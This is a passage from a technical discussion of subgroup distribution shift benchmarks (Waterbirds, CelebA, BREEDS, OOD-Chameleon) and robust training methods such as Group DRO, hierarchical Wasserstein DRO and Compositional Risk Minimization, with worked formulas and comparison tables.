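Chance alone would usually produce a much smaller shift than this. If a share r of a group has some attribute, a random sample of n members contains none with that attribute with probability (1 − r)^n. For a sample of 56, this probability is about 6% if 5% of the group has the attribute, and about four in a million if 20% does. In the 20% case, the sample would typically contain between 8 and 14 such members, where the true share corresponds to about 11. That difference may make a training method that relies on the sample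 perform worse, but it is far smaller than the shift in a group with no seabirds.

The argument is even weaker for larger groups. If only 1% of blond men had an attribute, fewer than one in a million samples of 1,387 blond men would lack it. The altered group in Colored MNIST has about 3,000 training images, which is hard to describe as too few to represent the group. Chance also doesn't explain why every member of the group in the test set has the attribute that was missing from training.

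A complete separation therefore needs a systematic cause that affects only one group. Something close to this could happen with the birds. Seabirds come ashore mainly to breed, so a photographer who worked only outside the breeding season might collect pictures of ducks on land and on water but of seabirds almost entirely over water. A classifier trained on those pictures might then be used at a nesting colony. The colony would not be in a bamboo forest like the one in the Waterbirds backgrounds, but the original benchmark has that problem too. An inland photographer would be a worse match, because seabirds would also be missing from the water scenes.

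It is harder to think of a reason why glasses would be missing only from blond men. The most plausible reason would be a much smaller dataset, in which a rare feature of a rare group could easily be absent by chance. The rotation of the digits has no plausible real-world cause. A camera held sideways would rotate every image, but here the rotation depends on the final label, after random flipping.

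The group's training and test members do not overlap at all on the chosen attribute, so its composition changes as much as any split could change it. Jo and colleagues call the changes "subtle" and the change of species moderate, which may be fair as a description of how the images look, since a merganser and a cormorant are not so different. They also present the modifications as reflecting cases in which underrepresented groups become more frequent. In CelebA, however, blond men make up about 0.9% of both the original training set and the original test set, and keeping only those with glasses would make them rarer in the test set.

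There is a better defence of the test half of the design, which is to treat it as a stress test. Worst-group accuracy already works this way, since nobody expects to meet a population made up entirely of waterbirds on land. A test group in which every man wears glasses applies the same idea one level down. If a classifier gets a share a₀ of blond men without glasses right and a share a₁ of those with glasses, its accuracy on a group in which a share r wear them is

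(1 − r) a₀ + r a₁.

With a₀ at 90% and a₁ at 60%, for example, accuracy on the group would be 87% if one man in ten wore glasses and 75% if half of them did. The shifted test measures only a₁. A second test group of blond men without glasses would supply a₀, and the two values would be enough to calculate accuracy for any mixture.

The training half is harder to defend in this way, because the formula describes one fixed classifier trained without any blond men with glasses, and most real collections of any size would include a few. A handful might raise a₁ considerably, or might barely change it, as with the 56 waterbirds on land that an ordinary network memorised without learning to recognise new ones. Testing this would require varying the number of blond men with glasses in the training set.

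## What other ways are there to make training and test groups differ?

In the glasses split, none of the blond men in training wear glasses, and all of those in the test do. Other designs change a group gradually, change every class at once, use an algorithm to choose the split, or use existing differences between places and years. A low score means something different in each design.

### Changing a group by degrees

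If we measure a classifier's accuracy separately on blond men with glasses and blond men without, we can calculate its accuracy on any test mixture of the two groups. Let s be the share of blond men in the training set who wear glasses. Unlike changing the test mixture, changing s means training the method again to measure how it performs, because each value of s gives a different training set.

Suppose the builders fix the training group at 1,200 blond men and swap some of the men without glasses for men with glasses. (If they only added men, the group would grow along with s, and the extra images alone might raise the score.) Here are invented accuracies on blond men with glasses for two training methods:

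| Men with glasses among the 1,200 | 0 | 12 | 24 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Method A | 60% | 74% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Method B | 70% | 72% | 74% | 76% | 78% |

The all-or-nothing split gives only the column for zero, where B is ten points ahead. When the training set includes a dozen blond men with glasses, A is slightly better, and its lead grows as more are added. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects a real collection to include a few such men, although it would rank second on the original benchmark.

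Measuring the curve requires images as well as training runs. If one blond man in ten wears glasses, CelebA has about 175 images of blond men with glasses. The largest training group in the table uses 120, which leaves 55 for the test and gives a standard error of about 6.6 points on an accuracy of 60%. But every model is tested on the same 55 images, so comparisons between points on the curve are less noisy than any single point.

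Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, built a tool that grades shifts in this way, but between groups rather than within them. It resamples an annotated dataset such as CelebA to reach a chosen size n and three chosen shift sizes, each between 0 and 1:

- d_sc is the share of training examples whose label and attribute agree.
- d_ls is the share with one of the two labels.
- d_cs is the share with one of the two attribute values.

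The test set has equal numbers from all four groups, so a value of 0.5 means no shift. Together with n, the three values determine the group sizes. If label 1 goes with attribute 1, the group that has both contains

n (d_sc + d_ls + d_cs − 1) / 2

examples, and the other three sizes follow by subtraction. For the Waterbirds training set, counting waterbirds and water as 1, the values are 0.950, 0.232 and 0.259. The formula then returns the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Some triples are impossible because they would make a group size negative.

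None of the three measures changes when the shift is within a group. For example, all three would stay the same if you replaced every seabird among the waterbirds on land with a duck. A benchmark with shifts within a group needs at least one more number, such as s.

Jiang and Teney's results do support grading. They generated 720 tasks from CelebA and compared five training methods on them, and the best method depended on the task. They recommend ERM, or oversampling the small groups, for mild shifts. For severe shifts they recommend undersampling the large groups, provided the dataset is not too small. On the CelebA tasks they set aside for evaluation, with a pretrained ResNet-18, the average worst-group error was 57.8% for ERM and 49.8% for undersampling. Picking the best method for each task would have lowered it to 44.9%. So the crossing curves in the invented table are at least plausible.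 Nobody has used this tool, which handles only binary labels and binary attributes, to measure whether the ranking of methods also changes as a within-group shift grows.

### Several shifts at once

A different way to vary the difficulty is to combine shifts of different kinds. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, start from three basic shifts that they take from Wiles and colleagues (2022). Their simplest example is dSprites, a set of synthetic images in which the label is a shape (square, ellipse or heart). The object's colour, the background colour and the object's size each take three values, and all 81 combinations are equally common in the test. The training set departs from this balance in one of three ways:

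- In a *spurious correlation*, the squares are red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue.
- In a *low data drift*, red images are much rarer than yellow and blue ones.
- In an *unseen data shift*, there are no blue images at all.

Jeon and colleagues combine shifts by assigning them to different attributes. For instance, the object's colour can correlate with its shape while the training backgrounds are only orange and green. This gives 33 training sets for each of five annotated datasets. The researchers leave in 1% of counterexamples, so the correlations are not quite complete.

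Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods and found that combined shifts are usually harder than single ones. The exception was spurious correlation, which was harder alone than the other two shifts together, and adding either of them to it barely lowered accuracy. They conclude that the hardest shift dominates, but part of this may be a floor effect. A classifier that judges only by colour gets a third of the balanced dSprites test right, which is no better than guessing, so an unfamiliar background can't lower its accuracy much further. ERM has the same problem on the shifted Colored MNIST, where its worst-group accuracy is close to zero even before the digits are rotated. The comparison also rests mainly on dSprites and CelebA, since the other datasets had too few images to keep the training sets equal in size.

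They also found that a method that helps against one shift tends to help against the others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, did best overall. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch averaged 62.4% on the five annotated datasets, compared with 71.5% with RandAugment, one kind of augmentation, and 63.3% with Group DRO. Jeon and colleagues report the same pattern on three datasets with natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from other years and regions, and tumour slides from other hospitals. Their results support this only for pretrained networks. Without pretraining, the plain ResNet-18 averaged 53.9% on these datasets, and all four kinds of augmentation scored lower.

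The glasses split doesn't fit this scheme, because Jeon and colleagues remove a value from the whole training set, whereas Jo and colleagues removed glasses from only one group.

### A missing value or a missing combination?

Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their benchmark, SubpopBench. Three of their four types of shift are spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance, which describe uneven proportions in training. The fourth, attribute generalization, fits the sideways digits well, but it fits the glasses split only if "blond man with glasses" counts as a separate attribute value.

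Unfamiliar parts may fully explain errors on sideways digits, but they are a poor explanation for errors on blond men with glasses. A control group would test this in both cases. For the digits, the builders could also rotate the green test images with label 1. If accuracy falls as far on those as on the red ones, the rotation itself causes the drop, which isn't specific to the minority group. For CelebA, the control is blond women with glasses, who are still in the training set. A network that does well on them but badly on blond men with glasses has trouble with the combination of attributes.

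Training data can also leave out one or more whole groups. Mahajan and colleagues remove all waterbirds on land. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) leave out many combinations of attributes. They sorted CelebA images by 14 binary attributes, including hair colour, gender, beard and smile, and used 74 of the combinations that occur, training on 51 and holding out 23. Each held-out combination differs from at least one training combination in a single attribute, just as a blond man with glasses differs from a blond man without them.

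One test for image generators holds out some combinations of attributes from training. Given one picture with a held-out combination, the model has to produce varied new pictures with the same combination. Sampling from the training combination that best fitted the picture was a poor substitute, covering only about 1% of the other real images with the picture's attributes.

A classifier could be trained and tested on the same split if one of the attributes, such as smiling, served as the label. The main advantage over the glasses split is that the results would depend less on a single attribute. A low score on blond men with glasses may be due to the glasses, which cover part of the face and change how the rest of it looks, while a low average over 23 combinations would be harder to explain by any one attribute. The test set would also be larger, with 9,914 held-out images, or about 430 per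 combination. However, the split would give less control, since the held-out combinations differ from their neighbours in different attributes, and glasses are not among the 14 attributes.

### New kinds of every class

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) changes the members of every class between training and test. It merges the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broader superclasses. Networks train on some of the original classes in each superclass and are tested on the rest. For example, a network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then have to recognize Dalmatians as dogs.

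The groupings come from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet uses, but Santurkar and colleagues had to rearrange it by hand. In WordNet, umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", though they look nothing alike. Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, and some entries have more than one parent, which would produce overlapping classes. In the revised hierarchy, each entry has one parent, and entries at the same depth are about equally specific.

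One of their four tasks, Living-17, works like this:

1. Take the part of the hierarchy under "living thing" and go down to level 5. Entries there include "ape" and "bear".
2. Keep the entries with at least four ImageNet classes below them, and use four from each. For "bear" these are the brown bear, the American black bear, the polar bear and the sloth bear.
3. Split each set of four at random, two for training and two for the test. One possible outcome is to train on brown and sloth bears and test on black and polar bears.
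4. Train a network to name the superclass, with 17 possible answers.

That task uses 68 ImageNet classes, 34 for training and 34 for test. The other tasks have 13, 30 and 26 superclasses, each containing 4 to 20 ImageNet classes.

The photographs need no new labels, because the old class labels now record the within-group attribute. Santurkar and colleagues point out that if no hierarchy exists, the work of making one grows with the number of classes rather than the number of images. Random assignment also avoids having to choose, as Jo and colleagues did, whether seabirds or waterfowl should go into training. Chance can still produce an easy or a hard split in a single superclass, but this should roughly even out over 17 superclasses.

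Santurkar and colleagues also checked that people can do the task. They showed annotators training images from two superclasses and asked them to sort test images into the two sets. They hid the superclass names so that annotators had to go by appearance, not by knowing that a Dalmatian is a dog. The annotators' accuracy fell only slightly on the new kinds, and for Living-17 and one other task the difference was within the margin of error. Jo and colleagues report no such check for the shifted Waterbirds. It would be informative there because someone who had seen only ducks, grebes and loons might not put a frigatebird with them, although the network does see frigatebirds over water.

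The networks lost far more accuracy than the people did. Their accuracy usually fell by more than 30% on the new kinds, though networks that were more accurate on the old kinds also kept a larger fraction of their accuracy. Retraining only the last layer on images of the new kinds recovered part of the loss, which means the networks already computed many of the features they needed but used them incorrectly. Training methods meant to resist noise and other image corruptions improved the ratio of new to old accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

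If each superclass counts as a group, BREEDS is a within-group shift that replaces the members of every group at once. Santurkar and colleagues call it a subpopulation shift, which is right if the groups are the original classes. BREEDS has no designated spurious attribute and no minority group, and each superclass has plenty of training images. Low scores on it therefore show that networks generalize badly to new kinds of a familiar class even when data are not scarce. A network might do worse on seabirds in the shifted Waterbirds for this reason alone, whatever it has learned about backgrounds. The shift in BREEDS could also be varied in degree, since Santurkar and colleagues mention a milder version in which the training and test sets contain the same kinds in different proportions.

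### Letting an algorithm choose the split

All of these designs need somebody to name the attribute that changes, but the t-SNE procedure that Jo and colleagues use to tune their method does not. Although they hold out the two ends of the t-SNE line only for validation, the same split could produce a test set for data without annotations.

Holding out the long-beaked birds at the top of the line would be a milder test than the glasses split, because the short-beaked birds at the bottom and everything in between stay in training. It would also be harder to interpret. t-SNE is good at keeping similar images close together but much less reliable about large distances, so the two ends of the line are not necessarily the two most different kinds of bird. Another random start or another network may give a different order. Jo and colleagues recognized the difference in beaks by looking at the pictures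 afterwards. An obvious check would be whether the line also separates seabirds from waterfowl, since the species names are available.

Other algorithms search for the split on which a predictor generalizes worst. In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), Bao and Barzilay train two networks against each other. A splitter divides the dataset into a training part and a test part, and a predictor learns from the first and is scored on the second. The splitter then moves correctly predicted test examples back towards the training part and keeps the others in the test part. After many rounds, the test part contains the examples that the predictor cannot learn to classify from the training part. Two constraints rule out trivial splits, such as putting a whole class in the test part. The relative sizes of the parts must stay near a chosen ratio, and each label must make up about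 the same share of both parts. The method needs no annotation beyond the labels. To produce a shift within the minority group, one would let the splitter move only members of that group.

A split can be hard without being meaningful, because mislabelled examples are hard too. In the original Waterbirds, three landbird species (western wood-pewee, eastern towhee and western meadowlark) are labelled as waterbirds. An algorithm that searches for hard splits would probably put these species in the test set, where a classifier would be marked wrong for correctly calling them landbirds.

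*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a search that keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the test data. The user chooses which variables' distributions may change, which must stay the same, and a proportion such as 20%. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size on which the model has the highest average loss. If the distribution of hair colour and gender is fixed, the group proportions stay the same and only the distribution within each group shifts. At 20%, the search would take the worst fifth of each group, such as 36 of the 180 test images of blond men in CelebA.

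The search selects people by the named variables, not by whether the model got them wrong, and this restriction matters. A model with 80% accuracy on the 180 men makes 36 mistakes, so a search that could pick any 36 men would pick exactly those and report an accuracy of zero. That result would be uninformative because it would be the same for any model with that score. With the restriction, the search returns a description such as "men with glasses in dark photographs", which someone can check. However, it cannot find problems with groups missing from the test set, such as blond men with glasses if none of the test images shows one.

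### Shifts that nobody designed

Tabular benchmarks often use records from different places, times or institutions instead of constructing a difference between training and test groups. Gardner and colleagues' TableShift has 15 such prediction tasks. One is to predict whether a hospital patient will be readmitted, where training and test patients came to the hospital by different routes. Liu and colleagues' WhyShift includes an income prediction task in which the model is trained on Californians and tested on people in Puerto Rico.

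Such shifts are realistic by definition, unlike the rotated digits, but they change many things at once. Puerto Rico differs from California in how many people earn high incomes, in who they are and in what jobs they do, so it is unclear which difference caused a drop in accuracy.

If the data record the label and a suspected spurious attribute, it is still possible to separate changes between groups from changes within them. The earlier formula for the difference in loss works for accuracy as well. Take two invented groups:

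| | Share in training | Share in test | Accuracy on training population | Accuracy on test population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 90% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Small group | 10% | 20% | 70% | 55% |

Overall accuracy falls from 88.0% to 81.4%. The change in group proportions, with each group's accuracy held at its old value, accounts for 2.0 of the 6.6 points. The remaining 4.6 come from lower accuracy within the groups, including 3.0 from the small group. The accuracies for the training population must be measured on new examples, or overfitting would look like a shift. A calculation like this on real data would help answer the objection to the designed benchmarks that nobody has shown how often minority groups change in practice. It would show which groups to examine, though not which attribute within them changed.

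### What text datasets would need

Each example in a text version of the glasses split needs three labels: the target, the spurious attribute and the within-group attribute. Text datasets often have the first two. Jiang and Teney generated 720 tasks from CivilComments and 180 from MultiNLI. CivilComments is a set of online comments marked as toxic or not and annotated for the identities they mention. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These annotations are enough to define groups, but they were not made to describe differences within a group, such as dialect, sarcasm or length of argument.

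Two ways around this need no new annotation. The first is to make the spurious attribute coarser, as BREEDS does with classes. For example, CivilComments records which religion a comment mentions. If the spurious attribute is only "mentions a religion", the particular religion can vary within a group, so the toxic comments in that group could mention Christianity in training and Islam in the test.

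The second way is to use information about where a text came from. MultiNLI records the genre of each pair of sentences. Its usual spurious attribute is a negation word in the second sentence, which tends to go with the answer "contradiction". For pairs where the second sentence has a negation word but still follows from the first, the benchmark's builders could draw the training examples from telephone conversations and the test examples from travel guides. The other groups would keep their mix of genres, so the model would see both genres in training.

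Splitting the data by dialect or sarcasm would require annotating the examples. A language model could do this cheaply, with people checking a sample, but its errors would put some examples on the wrong side of the split. Rewriting the test sentences would be riskier, because a small change in wording can affect whether a comment is toxic or whether one sentence follows from another.

| Design | What changes | Annotation needed | What a low score can show |
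|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses split | One attribute in one group, completely | Label, spurious attribute, within-group attribute | Failure on one missing combination |
| Graded glasses split | The same attribute, by degrees | The same, with enough examples of the rare kind | How many examples a method needs |
| OOD-Chameleon | Group sizes | Label and one binary attribute | Sensitivity to group proportions |
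| Concurrent shifts (Jeon and colleagues) | Frequencies of one to three attributes, across the whole training set | Label and three attributes | Which kind of shift costs most |
| Held-out combinations (Wang and colleagues) | Which of many combinations occur in training | Many attributes per image | Trouble with recombining familiar features |
| BREEDS | The kinds within every class | A hierarchy of classes | Failure on new kinds, with or without a spurious attribute |
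| t-SNE ordering | The most atypical fifth of each group | Group labels | Sensitivity to a difference that someone must then identify |
| Learning to Split | Whatever the predictor finds hardest | Labels only | A weak spot, or mislabelled data |
| TableShift and WhyShift | Everything that differs between two populations | A record of place, time or source | Loss under a real change with mixed causes |

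## Why does Group DRO not guard against this shift, and what might?

Group DRO minimizes the loss under the worst mixture of the training groups, and in the glasses split none of those groups contains a blond man with glasses. Let B be the set of all photographs of such men. A mixture assigns B the probability

Σ q_g P_g(B).

Every P_g(B) is zero, because three of the groups contain no blond men and the fourth contains only blond men without glasses. The sum is therefore zero whatever the weights q_g are, even if some are negative, as in an extension of Group DRO that Jo and colleagues mention.

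A classifier trained by Group DRO may still classify these men correctly, if it learns to judge hair alone. But the rule that makes an exception for men with glasses fits the training groups just as well, so the objective doesn't favor either rule. Which one the network learns depends on other things, such as its pretrained features.

Reweighting may even make glasses more useful as a clue. The invented training set from earlier has 900 men who are not blond, 100 of them with glasses, and 90 blond men, none with glasses. When a man's hair is hard to judge, the best guess under the original weights is "not blond", with or without glasses, which is right for 91% of the men. If Group DRO gives the two groups of men equal weight, guessing "not blond" for men with glasses and "blond" for the others is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for giving every man the same answer. Only experiments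 can show whether a real network uses this clue, but Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA did fall from 89.3% to 59.8% in the shifted version.

### Reweighting examples inside a group

Zhou and colleagues studied a related weakness of Group DRO, which is that it can only raise or lower the weight of a group as a whole. In their example, the label Y and the spurious attribute S are each 0 or 1, and there are two training groups of equal size. Suppose half of each group has S = 0:

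| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | half Y = 0, half Y = 1 | all Y = 0 |
| S = 1 | all Y = 1 | half Y = 0, half Y = 1 |

If group 1 has weight q, the share of examples with Y = 0 is 1 − q/2 when S = 0 and (1 − q)/2 when S = 1. The difference is always one half, so no choice of group weights weakens the correlation. Examples with S = 1 and Y = 0 would weaken it, but they are all in group 2, and raising that group's weight also raises the weight of its examples with S = 0 and Y = 0, which strengthen the correlation.

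Their remedy, group-conditional DRO, gives each example a weight as well as each group. The weights have to satisfy

q(g) ≤ p(g)/α and 1/N ≤ q(x, y ∣ g) ≤ 1/(β n_g),

where p(g) is the group's share of the training set, n_g is its number of examples, N is the total number of examples, and α and β are settings between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, for instance, an example can count for up to ten times its usual share of the group. The algorithm sorts each group's examples by their loss and gives the maximum weight to those at the top. The lower limit of 1/N leaves less weight to redistribute in a large group, so the algorithm raises a smaller fraction of its examples.

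To test this on CelebA, Zhou and colleagues divided the training set into two groups that did not correspond to hair colour and gender. One contained all 1,387 blond men, 1,387 non-blond men and 48,749 non-blond women. Blond men made up 2.7% of that group, and with β = 0.1 the algorithm could upweight about 7% of the group. Group-conditional DRO reached 82.9% accuracy on the worst of the usual four groups, compared with 43% and 46% for two versions of Group DRO and 40% for ERM. Average accuracy fell from about 96% to 89%.

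This would be useful in a graded version of the glasses split. If 12 of 1,200 blond men in the training set wear glasses, setting β to 0.1 can raise their share of the group from 1% to 10%. But no value of β can raise their share if the training set has no such men. Jo and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to any ambiguity set defined by an f-divergence (a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the training sample, because such a set can only reweight examples already in the sample.

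Weighting examples by their loss also gives extra weight to those with wrong labels, probably including the three mislabelled landbird species in the original Waterbirds. The method would then push the network to learn the examples it should ignore.

### Letting the members of a group move

Jo and colleagues' own method allows the members of each group to change as well as the group proportions. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture

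Σ q_g Q_g, with W_∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every group g.

The weights q_g are the same as in Group DRO, but each Q_g can be any distribution within a distance ε_g of the training distribution P_g. The set is called hierarchical because it has one level for the group proportions and another for the distribution within each group. If every ε_g is zero, it is the same set that Group DRO uses.

W_∞ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The common version, W_1, is the average distance moved, while W_∞ is the longest. If a tenth of a group moves by 10 units and the rest stays put, W_1 is 1 and W_∞ is 10. A limit of ε_g on W_∞ therefore lets every example move by up to ε_g.

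The distance between two images with the same label is the distance between their feature vectors, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Two photographs can therefore be close even if they differ in almost every pixel. The distance between images with different labels is infinite, so moving an image can't change its label.

Jo and colleagues give smaller groups a larger radius:

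ε_g = ε/√n_g.

In the original Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is √(3,498/56), or about 7.9, times the radius for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The tested values of ε correspond to radii between 0.047 and 0.376 for the smallest group, and between 0.006 and 0.048 for the largest.

The square root comes from sampling error, which shrinks at about that rate as a sample grows. It is less suitable when a group lacks a whole kind of member for a systematic reason. If CelebA had a hundred times as many blond men, but still none with glasses, the radius for a given ε would shrink to a tenth while the shift stayed as large. The rule suits the three shifted benchmarks partly because the group that changes is always the smallest, or tied for smallest, and it would protect least against a change within a large group.

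### From the ambiguity set to a training algorithm

No computer can search through every distribution in this set, so Jo and colleagues replace the problem with an easier one. Their Theorem 4.1 gets there in three steps:

1. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst Q_g for each group can be found separately from the weights.
2. Because W_∞ limits every move individually, the problem then splits by example. Each one moves to the point within ε_g where its loss is highest.
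3. Instead of searching over images for that point, the method searches over all feature vectors within the radius.

The new objective is

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g E_{P_g}[max over z′ of ℓ(z′, Y)],

where z′ ranges over the feature vectors within ε_g of the features of X, and ℓ(z′, Y) is the loss that the final layer has on z′.

This is an upper bound on the original objective, because some of the vectors z′ may not be the features of any image. Jo and colleagues expect the gap to be negligible in modern networks, though they say the assumption behind this is hard to prove. Even if the bound is loose, the true worst case can't exceed it, but the classifier may have to handle feature vectors that no image produces.

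In each iteration, the algorithm draws a group at random, with all groups equally likely, then draws an example from it and does the following:

1. It moves the example's feature vector one step in the direction that raises the loss. If the vector ends up more than ε_g away from where it started, the algorithm pulls it back to that distance.
2. It increases the group's weight according to the loss at the new position, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
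3. It updates the network to reduce the loss at the new position, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

For two classes and a linear final layer, we can work out where the vector goes. Let m be the log-odds that the network gives the correct label, and let w be the difference between the final layer's weight vectors for the two classes. A move of length ε_g lowers m by at most ε_g‖w‖, so with the usual cross-entropy loss the worst loss is

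log(1 + exp(−(m − ε_g‖w‖))).

Suppose ‖w‖ is 10 and the network classifies every training image correctly with m = 5, which gives a loss of 0.007. At the largest radii above, the worst loss is about 0.25 for a waterbird on land and 0.011 for a landbird on land. The small group therefore keeps gaining weight, even though the ordinary losses that Group DRO uses to set weights are almost equal across groups.

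In the formula, the worst direction is straight towards the decision boundary, and it is the same for every blond person in the training set. Moving a blond man's features in that direction lowers the network's score for "blond" but doesn't add glasses. In effect, the method requires a safety margin, which is larger for smaller groups. Glasses won't change the prediction if they push the features towards "not blond" by less than this margin. If the network has learned to treat glasses as strong evidence against blond hair, they may push the features further than that.

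One could check this by editing glasses into photographs of blond men and measuring how far the features move compared with ε_g. The result would depend on the scale of the features, which the objective doesn't fix. Doubling all the features and halving the final layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged, but the same radius then covers a change only half as large. The usual penalty on large weights limits such rescaling only indirectly.

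Experiments support the extra radius. With the learning rate and weight penalty fixed, Jo and colleagues found that raising ε above zero improved worst-group accuracy on the shifted versions of both Waterbirds and CelebA. They also tried standard Wasserstein DRO, which ignores groups and draws a single ball around the whole training distribution. It measured distance in the same feature space but had lower worst-group accuracy than their method at every radius. They attribute this to its lack of group weights and its single radius, but the comparison changes both at once. Running their method with the same radius for every group would show how much the rule for ε_g contributes.

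Their convergence proof covers a simpler case than their experiments. It shows that after T iterations the expected distance from the best achievable objective is at most proportional to 1/√T. The proof assumes fixed features and a loss that is convex in the parameters, which is roughly the situation when only the final layer is trained. In the experiments they trained ResNet-50, which is a non-convex optimization that also changes the features, and they say the guarantee does not extend to this.

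### A similar method for income data

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, reached nearly the same objective a month earlier, apparently independently. They also combine the worst mixture of groups with the worst distribution near each group, but they differ on how to measure and limit the movement. They use W_1, and they measure distance between the inputs and labels themselves rather than between learned features. Instead of fixing a radius, they charge for distance. A training example (x, y) moves to the point (x′, y′) that maximizes

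ℓ(θ; x′, y′) − γ c((x, y), (x′, y′)),

where c is the distance between the two points and γ is the price per unit of distance. A high price keeps examples almost where they are, which brings back Group DRO. The price is the same for every group, so small groups get no extra allowance.

Konti and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Race (White, Black or other) and income define six groups. The two smallest are Black high earners (555 people) and high earners of other races (501). To create the shift, they made every level of education equally common in the training sets and tested on data with the natural distribution of education.

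| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average of the six group accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8.2% | 54.7% |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 2.9% | 51.7% |
| Group DRO | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Konti and colleagues | 61.3% | 71.5% |

The method beat Group DRO by about five points on the worst group, though results for that group varied a good deal over the ten runs, by 3.9 points for Group DRO and 6.1 for the new method. The gap was larger in a second experiment, where the test sets ranged from 90% people with more education to 90% people with less. Worst-group accuracy in that experiment was 60–63% for the new method and about 40–45% for Group DRO. These comparisons use the best-performing γ for each method that has one, which favours those methods over Group DRO, which has no γ.

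This within-group shift is much milder than the glasses split. Education changes in many groups at once, and the training set includes people at every level of education, so giving more weight to the right training examples could in principle correct much of the shift without altering any of them. The experiment supports the combined objective, but it doesn't show that the method can handle types of people missing from training.

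Konti and colleagues prove convergence without assuming that the loss is convex, so their result can apply to neural networks. However, they prove only that the algorithm gets close to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the objective much. This may not be the best solution. The proof also requires γ, the penalty on moving examples, to exceed a bound on how sharply the loss curves as the inputs change. In the first experiment they set γ to 0.0001, the smallest value they tried, which may well be below that bound. With a penalty that small, the algorithm's 100 small steps probably limited how far examples moved more than the penalty did.

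### Composing known attributes

A safety margin protects against any small enough change, whatever its cause. Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), Mahajan and colleagues' method, uses more specific information. If the training data record who wears glasses, the classifier can combine what it learned about glasses from other people with what it learned about blond men.

This requires an assumption about how attributes combine. Let z = (z_1, …, z_m) be the attributes of an image x, such as hair colour, gender and glasses. Mahajan and colleagues assume that

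p(x ∣ z) = exp(−Σ_i E_i(x, z_i)) / Z(z).

Each E_i is an energy, a number that is low when the image fits the value z_i of attribute i. Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An energy can be any function of the image, but it can depend on only one attribute. So the evidence for blond hair in a given image has to be the same, up to a constant, whether we compare men with glasses or men without. The assumption would fail if, for example, blond hair looked different on men who wear glasses.

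When it holds, the logarithm of p(x ∣ z) is a sum with one term per attribute, and attributes can be added and subtracted. Applied to the glasses split, this gives

(blond, man, glasses) = (blond, man, none) + (non-blond, man, glasses) − (non-blond, man, none).

On the right-hand side, "non-blond", one "man" and the two "none" entries cancel, leaving the combination on the left. All three combinations on the right occur in the shifted training set. The logarithm of the missing distribution is therefore the same sum of the logarithms of the three known distributions, apart from a constant. A second sum, which uses blond women with and without glasses, should give the same answer, so comparing the two is a way to check the assumption.

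Group DRO fails here because it averages probabilities, and an average of zeros is zero. Adding logarithms multiplies and divides probabilities instead. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the effect with four round clouds of points in a plane, centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), with the last one missing from training. Every mixture of the other three consists of points from those three clouds. But multiplying the densities centred at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), dividing by the one centred at (1, 1) and rescaling the result gives exactly the missing cloud, because

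(−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1).

Their general theorem uses the discrete affine hull of the training combinations, which is the set of all combinations that can be written as a weighted sum of training combinations, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. In the glasses example, the weights are 1, 1 and −1. If a model has the additive form and matches the true distribution for every training combination, it also matches for every combination in the hull. They also prove that this guarantee can't extend beyond the hull. The hull grows quickly as combinations are added. With three binary attributes, four suitably chosen combinations are enough to reach all eight, and the glasses split has seven in training.

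CRM applies this without having to model images:

1. It trains a network to predict the whole combination of attributes from the image, using one energy term per attribute, the frequency of each combination and an adjustable constant for each.
2. It calculates the constants for all combinations, including missing ones, from the energies and the training images.
3. At test time, it treats every combination as equally common and computes the probability of each. Adding up the probabilities of all the "blond" combinations gives the probability that the person is blond.

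Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM by removing one group at a time from the training and validation sets and leaving the test set unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the removed groups. The last column gives Group DRO's accuracy when no group is missing.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CRM | Group DRO, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
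| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 91.0% |
| MetaShift (images) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

On Waterbirds, Group DRO loses its entire advantage over ERM when a group is missing. CRM does much better, though not all of its gain is due to composition. Logit correction, a simpler method that adjusts the network's outputs for how common the groups are, reached 75.5% on Waterbirds. It reached only 57.4% on CelebA, so CRM's advantage there is much larger. When Mahajan and colleagues skipped step 2, using the constants learned in training instead of recalculating them, CRM's accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.8% to 58.9%.

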